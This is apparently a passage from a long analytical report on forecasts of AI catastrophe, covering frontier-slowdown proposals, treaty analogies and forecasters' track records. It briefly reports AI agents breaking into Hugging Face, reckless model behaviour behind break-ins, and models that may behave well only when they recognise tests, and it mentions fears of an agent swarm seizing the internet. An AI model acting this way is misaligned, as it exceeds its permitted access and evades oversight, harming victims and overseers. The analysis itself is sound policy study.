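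Governments and companies have sped up the switch to quantum-resistant encryption. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that an executive order earlier in 2026 had already moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. NIST plans to retire older methods sooner, and Google's Chrome will stop trusting one common kind of key used to authenticate websites on March 15, 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several more years to replace their own systems.

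Even a quick switch to new encryption can't undo some harm. Adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, and some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*. New encryption won't protect messages that have already been copied. The replacements may not be perfectly safe either. Days before the joint statement, Anthropic published research that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two of them. An attack would almost certainly need a quantum computer and an enormous amount of computing power, and NIST remains confident in both replacements. Still, AI is now being used to test both the old methods and the new ones.

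### Signs that correction is falling behind

The responses of 2026 mostly support the first three premises. The early harms were small, and people noticed them and tried to fix the causes. The fourth premise is more doubtful, and several kinds of evidence would count against it.

One measure is how long known problems have gone unfixed. A large backlog of software flaws is tolerable if people fix the dangerous ones first. It would be much more worrying if serious flaws stayed open longer each year, or if attackers began exploiting a larger share of them.

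Who discovers incidents, and how soon, is another sign of whether detection is improving. It is improving if developers' own monitors catch most failures within hours, but not if victims and outside researchers keep finding them months later, however quickly companies act afterwards.

Repeated failures would be a stronger sign. Anthropic had already described the recklessness behind the July break-ins in reports on earlier models. If the same fault keeps returning in more capable models after each attempt to remove it, people are containing the damage without correcting the cause. The same would be true if fixes regularly took longer than the gap between model generations.

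The size of the harm matters most for a forecast of catastrophe. A low estimate is compatible with a hundred incidents in which a company loses a week's work. A rise from break-ins to hospital deaths, and then to an attack that killed thousands, would mean that warnings were not having enough effect. A long period without incidents would be harder to interpret, because models that recognise tests could behave well in them, and nobody would yet know how they behave elsewhere.

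## A slowdown imposed by governments or agreed by companies

If faults in AI appear faster than people can fix them, a slowdown could give people more time. A forecaster who thinks unrestrained AI would be very dangerous can therefore still give a low estimate of catastrophe if they expect governments or companies to restrain it in time and for long enough.

### What a slowdown could limit

Supporters often call this "pacing the frontier", the frontier being the most capable models. They don't all mean the same thing by it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows how it would work, so opponents attack supporters for things they don't want. The proposals differ mainly in which activity they would limit:

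| Activity | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A treaty banning training runs above a set amount of computation | Better methods that get more ability from the same computation |
| Deployment | A government review before a company releases a model | The company's own use of the model, unless the review covers it |
| Chips | US controls on the sale of advanced chips to China | Development in countries that have the chips |
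| Research | A waiting period before a new model may help to build the next one | Research by people and older models |

A forecaster who worries about AI speeding up its own improvement should care most about limits on training and research. A limit on deployment keeps a model from customers, but the company may still use it to build a better one.

Who acts also matters. A company can slow itself down, as Anthropic has begun to do. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve the next, and that it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among developers that they may soon need to slow down, though each would lose too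 much by doing it alone. Companies could agree on a common pace, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful agreements would be legally difficult without government support. One government can bind the companies on its territory, but stopping the work from moving elsewhere would take several governments acting together.

### From public fear to an enforceable treaty

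The usual argument for expecting a slowdown is that as AI becomes more frightening, restricting it becomes popular with voters, and legislators pass laws to do so. The leading states then realise that they share an interest in restricting AI, because an AI that escaped control would threaten the government whose companies built it as well as that government's enemies. They can enforce an agreement because training needs equipment that inspectors can count. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and a data centre that draws a gigawatt is hard to hide.

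In 2023 Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran a workshop with the Future of Life Institute, which had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. In one of the workshop's four scenarios for 2030, terrorists use a language model in 2026 to blackmail politicians in several countries with a mixture of real and faked material. The outcry leads the United States to propose a treaty banning training runs of more than about 10^28 operations. China resists, then joins because it can't otherwise get AI chips. The authorities can track how new chips are used and switch them off remotely.

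The scenario assumed that China would be at least five years behind, which made access to American chips a very strong incentive. In late 2026, the best Chinese models are only months behind. A fixed limit on computation would also weaken every year. If the training compute needed for a given ability keeps falling about tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, after two years a run at the limit would produce a model that had once needed a hundred times as much compute. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would subject more companies and universities to it, making inspection harder.

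### Cloning and nuclear weapons

Human reproductive cloning is a good example of successful restraint. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. By January 1998, 19 European countries had signed a treaty against cloning people, and dozens of countries have since banned it. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration, in 2005, and the US Congress never passed a federal ban. Yet nobody is known to have cloned a person, even though Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018.

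Attempts to prevent a nuclear arms race failed. In 1946, the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work. The Soviet Union, which was already building a bomb, refused, and tested one in 1949. By 1986 the world had roughly 70,000 warheads, nearly all American or Soviet. Treaties later cut the stockpiles but did not eliminate them. Only nine countries have the bomb today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have it by the 1970s.

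| | Cloning people | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from going ahead alone | Small | Military power | Military power and enormous revenue |
| Scarce material that inspectors can track | None | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips |
| Cheap to copy once made | No | No | Yes, if the model leaks or its developer publishes it |
| Main danger to the builder | Disgrace or prison | Retaliation | Retaliation, or losing control of the AI |

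The public is uneasy about AI, as it was about cloning, but unease was enough to stop human cloning partly because hardly anyone wanted to do it. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so a doctor who tried the same with people would have caused many failed pregnancies for very little benefit. No country feared that a rival would clone people first.

The incentives around AI look much more like those around the bomb. Both technologies also depend on a scarce material that is hard to make, which later helped to limit the bomb's spread. AI may be easier to restrain in one respect, because a government could fear losing control of its own systems. It could expect its own warheads to stay where it put them, so it mainly feared the other side's. But the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on serious limits only after more than twenty years of racing, and a similar delay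 with AI could be fatal if the first very capable systems are the most dangerous ones.

### Pressure for a slowdown in 2026

A slowdown would be popular in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64% of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) cites a September poll in which 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Neither poll measured how much people would give up for a slowdown, or whether they would change their vote over it.

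Many people in the industry also want a slowdown, or at least want one to be possible. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. In September, Amodei went further and called for a slower pace now, because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly by helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, endorsed his call within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

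In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development, but it has not become law. Reason (November 2026), in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, reports that Casar wants the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That bill is more plausible because some in the industry also want limits on using AI to improve AI. For example, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed on November 30 that the law should require a waiting period before a much more capable model may help improve later ones.

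Since August, the European Commission has had binding powers to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. These powers depend on access to the European market, so they are stronger against a model's release than against its training outside the EU.

The United States has a weaker system on paper, though perhaps not in practice. In June, President Trump signed an order for a voluntary review of frontier models before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, but PPC Land reports that the signed version allows 30, after the industry objected. The details are secret. Fortune (2026) describes reports that companies would have to limit their own employees' access to a model during the review. If so, the review would briefly slow research as well as releases. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a licensing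 system and argues that it is voluntary in name only, because other companies will have noticed that the administration had just used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market.

China's public position has also shifted. In September, Berkowitz wrote that nobody in China was having a similar "we'd-better-stop moment". In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026). The same month, China's economic planning agency said it would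 speed up AI legislation. The essay is good evidence that senior officials take loss of control seriously, but it doesn't commit China to any action.

### The race, open models and the missing limit

Trump is the most obvious obstacle to a slowdown. He told the United Nations on September 22 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Kovac 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). He said in the same speech that whoever wins at AI wins, and that he would not "stifle growth". Just before the assembly, more than 20 mostly European countries urged binding safety measures. Neither the United States nor China joined them (Roytburg 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

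A week later, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in outside auditors, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements, and companies could comply fully without delaying the training of any model. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that the accord's vague mention of future laws leaves room for something tougher. The United States and China have also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which might eventually help them agree on more.

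Fear of China limits how much of a slowdown even people who want to slow down will accept. Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or unrestrained Chinese projects will overtake them. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States has more room to slow down. Its real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, which matters more as AI improves because extra compute then means extra AI researchers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues of the AI Futures Project add, in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), that Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal American methods, so an American slowdown would also slow China. Both arguments are reasonable, but governments would have to be persuaded, and they have good reasons to fear being wrong.

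*Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, make a slowdown harder to enforce. American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese open-weight models, and a congressional report warned that removing them later would take years (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, The Record, November 2026). No government can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. A limit on training could still delay the next model, but only if it covered developers who publish their models.

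Some critics also distrust the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while his own company was winning the race, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their proposal was a bid to write rules that suited them. Anthropic has since taken small steps on its own, which partly answers that challenge.

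Fear of AI may also fade. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, counts roughly one wave of alarm a year since the open letter of 2023. That letter had more than 25,000 signatures within five weeks, but no pause followed. The alarm of 2026 has stronger support, including evidence from real break-ins and backing from the companies. But as of December 5, 2026, no law or treaty sets a binding limit on how fast anyone may train frontier models.

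### How much time the proposals would buy

The proposed steps would delay AI progress only briefly compared with the time between now and 2100. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate their effects, assuming that the waiting periods stay in force throughout the rapid phase of AI progress. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

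| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, Amodei's proposal for the law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, Anthropic's own policy | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In one model, Anthropic's six-week delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

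Like a short plateau, a five-month delay does almost nothing by itself. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.2% each year, the delay would lower the total risk by 2100 by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Any larger benefit has to come from what people do with the time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require a deal with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also doubts that careful work and moderate caution would be enough. If Lifland is right, a forecaster who relies on a slowdown needs an international one, and nobody has publicly begun to negotiate that.

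Few published probabilities bear on such a slowdown, and those that do are weak evidence. The Metaculus workshop had about 20 participants, and on average only five or six answered each question. Metaculus warns against treating the results as fully authoritative. Two forecasts considered how policies on AI hardware would affect the number of leading developers in 2030, meaning those whose training runs came within a factor of ten of the run that produced transformative AI. The chance of more than ten such developers was 51% in one case and 68% in the other. These figures suggest that a treaty might have to bind many developers, though they don't give the chance of a treaty.

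The 2023 sceptics gave a 20.4% chance to a world in 2100 where powerful AI exists but is not widely used. That figure also covers AI that is too expensive, so their probability for a deliberate slowdown must have been lower. Leicht predicts that governments will try to control the pace of AI progress fairly soon, once the speed itself starts to frighten people, but gives no probability. An attempted slowdown is much more likely than one that works and lasts.

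### Relying on other people's fear

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% without a slowdown and 0.5% with an effective one. To reach an overall estimate of 1%, the forecaster has to be about 95% sure that the slowdown will happen. Governments would accept a slowdown only if they believed the risk without one was something like 10%. But the published figure is 1%, and a minister who reads it may conclude that AI is fairly safe and that a slowdown would be a waste of money. If that reaction cut the chance of a slowdown to 50%, the forecaster's estimate would have to rise to more than 5%.

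Some participants in the 2022 tournament reasoned this way. In Hadshar's summary, they expected people to keep AI out of critical systems "because this will be seen as risky". Amodei reasons similarly. He writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and he campaigns for those choices because he doesn't think they will happen by themselves.

A forecaster can logically give a low estimate because they expect restraint. Few people die from handling cyanide in laboratories, because everybody knows that it is poisonous. A forecast of few deaths next year would be correct, but it wouldn't show that cyanide is harmless. In the same way, a low estimate that counts on restraint is a prediction about people's behaviour, and it gives no reason to oppose restraint.

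Forecasters who think other people exaggerate the danger may put the risk at only 1% even without a slowdown, so expecting one hardly changes their estimate. A slowdown can turn a high estimate into a low one only for forecasters who largely agree with people who are worried about what unrestrained AI would do. These forecasters would inform governments better by publishing two figures, one with a slowdown and one without.

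For a slowdown to happen, the people with the power to act must also share the fear. Trump told the United Nations that those who warn about AI are the same people who wrongly predicted disaster from global warming. Some of the sceptics in 2023 made a similar argument, citing predicted disasters that never came. Whether or not this reasoning is sound, a slowdown becomes less likely when a president adopts it.

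A slowdown could also lose support because it worked. One of those sceptics cited the Y2K computer bug as a disaster that never happened, but programmers had spent years repairing the systems it threatened, and people still argue about how many of the repairs were necessary. If a slowdown prevented serious accidents for ten years, many voters would ask why they still needed it. To protect people until 2100, it would have to stay in place for decades despite those doubts.

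## How the assumption of slow change has fared since 2022

Most low estimates depend on AI developing or spreading slowly. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, but many of the people who gave these estimates also made forecasts for 2024, 2025 and 2026. Those who expected slow change have done badly on AI's abilities and well on its effects on the wider economy, but there is almost nothing to score on the danger itself.

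### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve on four tests:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
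| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups thought these results unlikely, and the superforecasters thought them much less likely than the experts did. If the four results were independent, multiplying the probabilities would give a ratio of about 65 to one in favour of the experts' expectations. If they were a single event, the ratio would be only about 2.5 to one. The right figure is probably nearer to the lower one, because the same general improvement in language models probably explains most of each result.

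The superforecasters also underestimated spending. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that their median forecast for the computing cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive run was already higher. Many forecasters had multiplied the current cost by a modest factor. After 2024, they expected spending to double about every eight years, which would put the largest run at roughly $300 million in 2050. The cost of training leading models has instead risen about 3.5-fold a year.

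That mistake affects forecasts of when AI might become dangerous. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, had built a model of when someone could afford enough computing power to train AI as important as the Industrial Revolution. In 2022, Cotra's median date for such AI was 2040. Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures into the model and got a median of about 2090, mainly because they expected spending to grow so slowly. The superforecasters would probably have rejected the model, but their direct forecasts implied even slower progress. With their figures, the model gives about a 35% chance of enough computing power by 2070. When asked directly about AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year, they gave a 3.75% chance by that date.

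Some of the teams knew their forecasts relied on slow change. In the rationales Hadshar summarises, one team said its members disagreed mainly about whether to project from the impressive models of the previous year or two, or to take a long view of about 75 years of over-optimistic predictions. Another warned that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI". The long view proved less accurate than projecting from recent models, at least over the next three years.

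### Where caution worked

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper by 2024. The median superforecaster predicted $4.50 a kilogram and the median expert $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove directly from the air. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times the true figure, and the experts' was 60 times.

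Forecasters don't underestimate every new technology. On both climate questions, the superforecasters were less wrong than the experts because they expected less change, the same tendency that made their AI forecasts worse. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

Two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend, beat the individual forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

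This is limited support for expecting an ordinary future, because the two rules agree only about things that hardly change. They differ sharply on AI test scores. The no-change rule would have predicted that models in 2025 would still fail the tests they failed in 2022, while the trend at least pointed to higher scores. The no-change rule is also a poor guide to catastrophes, because it gives extinction a probability of zero and would look accurate until extinction happened.

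### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

The tournament closed before ChatGPT was released, which partly excuses its participants for expecting slow change. The forecasts that Todd scored in October 2026 came from people who had seen several generations of chatbots, yet most of those forecasts still underestimated the pace of change.

The clearest miss was on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems that range from undergraduate to research level. In August 2025, Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. His forecasts were higher than most of the panel's. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

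Part of that last jump came from repairs to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that a review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June version corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). A model could hardly have scored 94% on the faulty version, so the final score isn't quite comparable with the forecasts. The forecasts were still too low, since GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the original problems below research level, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

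OpenAI paid for the test and has most of the problems and solutions, which might also have inflated its models' scores. Epoch AI withholds some problems from OpenAI to check for this. GPT-5.4 Pro did somewhat worse on the withheld problems in the easier tiers and better on them in the hardest tier, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Other forecasts also underestimated AI progress. Todd predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast of any group on the panel, but AI scored 53% a year early. By the spring, AI's time horizon had also reached the level most panellists forecast for the end of 2026, though Todd's forecast of six hours still looked on track in October.

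Almost everyone underestimated AI's progress in mathematical research. In December 2024, a survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports a much bolder median forecast from 2025 of a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the prize problems by 2040, which is still only about 6% a year if spread evenly. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. By his account, AI solved one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude followed in November.

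Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. On a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a test on which AI scores very low may be only a few steps from being solved. Sensible, cautious people can easily make both mistakes, which may be why so many did.

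Forecasters did better on the economy. Todd and most others expected that AI would not have a large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't. They slightly underestimated how much people would use AI at work. Most expected it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

The heads of AI companies were the main group to overestimate the pace of change. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months took between six and 18 months. His review is not a neutral sample, because he chose which forecasts to write about and had argued publicly in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030. But he judges his own predictions harshly, and the scores and revenues are public.

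### Forecasters who expected fast change

People who expected rapid progress have a better record on AI's abilities. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted, around the start of 2025, where AI would be at the end of that year:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
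| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple office tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Most of the median forecasts of AI's abilities were close, and one was too high. But the respondents were an unusual group who already followed AI closely. Most found the survey through the social media posts and newsletter of the AI Digest, which ran it. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. A survey of people who thought AI was overhyped might have produced much lower medians.

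The record also depends on which questions were asked. A forecasting question needs a result that nobody can dispute, so question writers tend to pick tests that a computer can mark. AI also improves fastest on those tasks, and companies sometimes train for the best-known tests. Questions about whether AI could manage a hospital ward or choose a good research project would be much harder to score, and people who expect slow change might do better on them. The record is therefore good evidence about how AI is progressing on work that is easy to check, but weak evidence about its progress on other work.

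Respondents who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 were no more accurate about AI's abilities than those who expected it later. The second group was slightly more accurate, though the difference could easily be chance.

*AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of rapid change, predicted faster change than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that the measurable parts of their scenario were happening at about 65% of the predicted speed, and by July they had raised the estimate to about 75%. An error of that size moves an event from 2027 to 2028 or 2029. The tournament's superforecasters, by comparison, had given a median date of 2060 for a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems and learn a difficult Atari game.

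Even people who expected AGI soon were swayed by recent news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks well-known forecasters' predicted dates. During 2025, everyone who changed their date except Todd moved it later. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. Forecasters who weigh evidence well shouldn't drift together like this very often, because they should already have allowed for the news they expect.

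### Revenue

Revenue is the one measure that both camps have underestimated. The respondents in the AI Digest survey were probably more enthusiastic about AI than almost anyone, yet their median revenue forecast was about half the true figure. Their 80% confidence ranges included the true figure only 58% of the time.

The survey had given respondents an out-of-date starting point of $4.7 billion, but the companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The outdated figure explains only part of the error. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure would have given about $19 billion, but revenue grew nearly fivefold.

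The underestimates continued in 2026. Superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but it passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may prove too high.

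Sales this large are evidence against the idea that customers hesitate to pay for AI. But $100 billion is only about 0.1% of world output, so revenue can double again without any visible effect on GDP. Revenue also comes before the changes to working methods that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades, because customers pay as soon as they start using a product.

### From forecasting errors to risk estimates

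The errors matter most to forecasters who rely on a plateau. Take again the forecaster who reaches 1% by being 90% sure of a plateau and putting the risk at 10% without one. Suppose, for illustration, that progress as fast as that of the past four years was four times as likely without a plateau as with one. Their confidence in the plateau should then fall to about 69%, and their estimate should rise to about 3%, which is no longer low. Someone who always expected rapid progress until 2030 and a halt afterwards has seen nothing surprising and needn't change their estimate.

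The best-known low figures come from people who expected slow progress. The tournament's superforecasters, who put the chance of extinction at 0.38%, also forecast that the largest training run of 2024 would cost $35 million. Superforecasters have since moved towards expecting faster change, so the 2022 figure reflects a view of AI that many of them no longer hold. But their views of AI's eventual importance have shifted only modestly. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated its question about AI's impact by 2040, 15% of participants had raised their forecast by more than one level on its scale, 11% had lowered theirs by as much, and the rest had stayed close to their old answer.

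The evidence on slow diffusion is more favourable. Forecasters who expected little effect on GDP by 2026 were right, but Todd, who takes the prospect of AGI by 2030 seriously, expected the same. We therefore can't use this prediction to tell which side is right about 2040.

Neither side's forecasting record tests its estimates of conditional risk. In the tournament, the correlation between accuracy on the short-range questions and estimates of long-term risk was close to zero. Waiting a few more years won't help much, because both groups were almost certain that AI would not cause a catastrophe by 2030. The superforecasters put the chance at 0.01% and the experts put it at 0.35%. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, the odds will shift towards the superforecasters by about a third of one per cent.

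A few resolved questions bear more directly on dangerous abilities. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high during 2025. A model could earn the high rating by giving people with only basic training meaningfully better help in creating such a threat. The median respondent gave the increase a 30% chance, and it happened. Epoch AI notes that superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated this kind of help in a separate study. If people who worry about AI and people who mostly don't have both been too slow to expect dangerous abilities, that is some reason to raise an estimate of misuse. But the rating describes what a model can do, and a forecast of deaths also depends on who would try to use it and who would stop them.

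Those questions are about people, and forecasters have a poor record on them. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the forecasters who best predicted AI's abilities have done much worse at predicting politics and culture. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, later an author of *AI 2027*, correctly foresaw chatbots, AI agents and the size of the largest training runs. He also expected a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps, and was largely wrong about both. *AI 2027* described China merging its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but they still compete. Respondents to the AI Digest survey overestimated the number of Americans who would name technology as the country's biggest problem by a factor of about three.

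Nardo was writing about people who expect rapid change, but the same weakness affects low estimates. A forecaster who expects governments to slow AI down, or companies to fix each fault in time, is also predicting how politics and institutions will behave. Extending past trends helps little with either, and nobody has yet shown much skill at predicting them.

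## Signs that would tell a plateau, slow diffusion and continued scaling apart

A plateau, slow diffusion and continued scaling imply different things about the next few years, so forecasters can find out which future they are in well before 2100 by writing down what each would look like by 2028 or 2030 and comparing that with events. This is difficult mainly because many of the events that attract attention are about equally likely in two of the three futures.

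### How much an event should change a forecast

The *likelihood ratio* of an event is its probability in one future divided by its probability in another. A forecaster who has just seen the event multiplies the old odds by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(event | first future) / P(event | second future)

Suppose a forecaster thinks a plateau and continued scaling are equally likely, and then a leading company releases a disappointing model. If such a release had a 60% chance of happening in a plateau and a 20% chance under continued scaling, the odds become three to one in favour of a plateau. They shouldn't move further, because companies occasionally release bad models even when AI is improving quickly.

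An impressive event can have a likelihood ratio close to one. Companies train their models for the best-known tests, so scores on those tests can keep rising for a while even in a plateau, and another record is weak evidence of which future has arrived. A useful signpost needs a large ratio, but it also has to come early and be measurable. An AI attack that killed a billion people would separate the futures very well, but it would come far too late to help.

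### The continued-scaling world in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave the most detailed description of a world in which scaling continues. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, each following from the last, and tried to give numbers that people could check later.

The scenario follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In 2025 its AI agents are unreliable but useful to programmers. The company focuses on AI that can speed up AI research. It automates much of its programming in 2026, and by March 2027 it has an AI that outperforms its best human programmers. AI then takes over the research and becomes superintelligent before the end of the year. The story has two endings, a "race" and a more hopeful "slowdown".

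Many readers took 2027 as the date the authors expected. The authors later added a note explaining that 2027 was the single most likely year and that their median dates were later. In their joint statement with Kapoor, three of them gave medians of 2028, 2031 and 2031.

### How closely events have followed the scenario

By July 2026, on the authors' estimate, events had moved at about 75% of the scenario's speed. The individual results, mostly from the February review by Lifland and Kokotajlo, are more mixed than that average suggests:

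| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score at fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation of an AI company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China's lag behind the best American models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |

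In August, the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's, depending on which measures it counted and how it averaged them. Its largest error was to expect much more public attention to AI than surveys have found. It also judged that Anthropic and OpenAI hadn't reached the security level that the scenario gives OpenBrain by this stage.

A scenario that comes true at three-quarters speed is weaker evidence for continued scaling than it sounds, because most of the measures behind that figure track computing power, revenue and test scores, which can also rise quickly under slow diffusion. How much AI speeds up AI research is the best measure for telling continued scaling from slow diffusion. Until the autumn, that measure was the furthest behind schedule, partly because the estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began had been lowered.

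Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures from METR's November report on Anthropic. METR's best estimate is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on an index of capabilities since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speedup.

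In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave only a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029.

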